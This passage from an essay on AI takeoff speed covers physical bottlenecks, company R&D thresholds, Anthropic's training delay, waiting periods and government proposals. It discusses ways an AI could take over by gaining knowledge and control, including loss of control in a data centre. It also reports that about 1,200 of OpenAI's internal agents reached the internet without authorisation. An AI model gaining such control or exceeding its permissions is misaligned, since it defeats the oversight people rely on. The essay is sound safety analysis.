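Breaking any link stops this route. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 33% chance, or 3% if each had a 50% chance. But multiplying these probabilities could make the risk look much too small, because the links aren't independent. Poor security, for example, would make both knowledge and control easier to get. A catastrophe could also happen slowly, or through an AI that wasn't superintelligent but already controlled something important.

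The competence link follows almost automatically from the others, and the misuse link is largely the alignment problem. The argument about speed is therefore mainly about how quickly an AI could gain knowledge and control. Luuk thinks it usually couldn't gain them quickly in the physical world. An AI that wanted to build a new biological or nanotechnological weapon would have to do experiments, and its intelligence wouldn't speed up steps such as growing a cell culture.

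He tests this with a simple model. With probability β, an agent picks the most promising hypothesis to test next, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a proportion *r* of all the hypotheses would lead to progress, its chance of picking a useful one is:

π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose a superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9 and an ordinary one has a β of 0.1. If half of the hypotheses are useful, their chances of picking a useful one are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent agent finds useful hypotheses only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, it finds them 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds nine times (0.9/0.1), however rare useful hypotheses become.

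In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to make all the discoveries in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long. Adding ten steps that required outside approval cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Approvals slow a clever agent proportionally more because it spends less time on everything else.

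The ceiling of nine comes from numbers Luuk chose for the two agents, not from measurements. The agents' intelligence also stays fixed, so the model can't represent recursive self-improvement. Luuk acknowledges that it leaves out competition between AI developers and the reuse of earlier discoveries. The model still supports the general point that no amount of intelligence removes the time a necessary experiment takes.

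Physical bottlenecks offer some protection against new weapons but much less against loss of control in a data centre, because AI research and breaking into computers are both mostly digital. Luuk accepts that knowledge and control could both come quickly in purely digital settings, and that an AI might misuse an existing dangerous system that is poorly protected. Stan reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were not superintelligent, but the incident shows that a leading company's restrictions can fail.

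Luuk proposes limiting what AI systems can do and know. Important actions would need approval from more than one person, through a separate channel or a physical key. An AI that fooled one employee would still lack the authority to act. He adds that people would have to set up these limits beforehand, because nobody could reduce the intelligence of a running system faster than a fast takeoff increased it.

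### The companies' warning levels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised to take precautions when AI reaches certain levels of ability in AI R&D. This table compares the frameworks they published in April, May and September 2025, respectively.

| Company | Lower level | What it triggers | Higher level | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security | Fully automated AI R&D, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
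| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Strong security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals | About two years of average progress in one year | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Strong security and a safety review before large-scale use | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale use |

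The definitions differ so much that a model could reach the higher level in one framework but not another. A threefold acceleration, for example, would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Most of the precautions are security measures, which would protect a lead and help prevent the theft of dangerous models but would not slow the loop. Only OpenAI's higher level explicitly requires a halt. One of that level's two tests would also be met too late in a fast takeoff, because after three months at five times the 2024 pace, a company would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress.

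Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an updated threshold for automated AI R&D, in the same year that its models began to approach the old one. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, since a vague one is hard to apply, but doing so also lets a company move a limit just as it becomes inconvenient.

METR's review of that report is the best test so far of how such a threshold works in practice. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's 15 July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger becomes serious, and a model can speed up research considerably without being able or inclined to cause a catastrophe.

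According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With this much uncertainty, the company can't be sure whether it has crossed a threshold of exactly 2, and it has to decide whether to treat 1.97 as a warning.

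The evidence for low risk is also getting weaker. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic was less sure of its rating because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to the blog post on the newer report. Once a test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, it can't show how close the next model is to a threshold.

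### Six weeks and two to three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety incident had prompted the decision. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could help safety research keep up.

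Lifland reports that, in his group's model, postponing a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during those six weeks. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, six more weeks of research make the postponed run about 14% more efficient. The company can also keep improving its existing models and use its chips for experiments.

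Amodei calls the delay very substantial because six weeks is a large part of a typical lead over American competitors. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that hardly changes when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level. The modelled days may also understate the delay's value if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its security, because that benefit would last.

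Amodei also wants a law to prevent "full RSI", in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Since companies already use AI for much simpler improvements, he proposes a waiting period instead of a ban on all AI-assisted research. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

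A waiting period slows growth more than a single delay because it applies to every generation. In Ord's terms, it sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a vertical asymptote. If monthly cycles each improve capability by 20%, capability grows ninefold in a year. Adding a wait of 60 to 90 days to every cycle, with no improvement during the wait, reduces that growth to a factor of 1.7 to 2.1.

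The real effect would be smaller, because research with older models would continue. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI R&D by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He generously assumes that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to models that were significantly more capable, companies might improve their models in steps small enough to avoid it.

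Lifland supports waiting periods but prefers caps on the computing power companies can use for AI R&D. His larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. This is far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Even if his estimates of delay are too low by half, none of Anthropic's present measures would provide close to the many years he thinks are needed.

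### Proposals for governments

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint warning about an intelligence explosion through the University of Cambridge's Programme on AI Science & Policy. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports that in one of their scenarios a year's advances take weeks. The researchers estimate that once AI can do R&D at an expert level, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

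The authors also say that such an explosion is far from certain, because limited computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. But if it happened, they write, "the window for action may close". They want governments to prepare now by requiring companies to report incidents, bringing in independent evaluators and creating ways to pause some AI work. Several of the authors help run companies that such regulation would restrict, which makes their warning more credible in one respect.

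Other groups want faster or firmer action. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined their argument and found good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but less understanding of how much automation would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. It still supported some preparation. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

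In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. Even that schedule is optimistic, because the draft had only one Republican backer in early December 2026.

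A limit on growth also needs a measure that companies can't easily game and that keeps working as models improve. Benchmarks are a poor choice because models reach the maximum score. Ord's proposal that leading companies should report their generation times avoids part of this problem. The time from one pretraining run to the next is a documented fact, and a steady fall in that time would be a warning even if nobody agreed on how capable the models were. Regulators would still have to define a generation carefully, since a company that updates its model every week has no obvious point where one generation ends and the next begins.

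In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson suggests three other signs to watch: the pace of software progress, AI's ability to complete difficult R&D tasks alone, and the productivity of employees who use it. He argues that companies should have outside oversight and strong security by the time these signs appear. By late 2026, all three had appeared to some extent at Anthropic. The company had outside evaluators but was still delaying a training run to improve its security.
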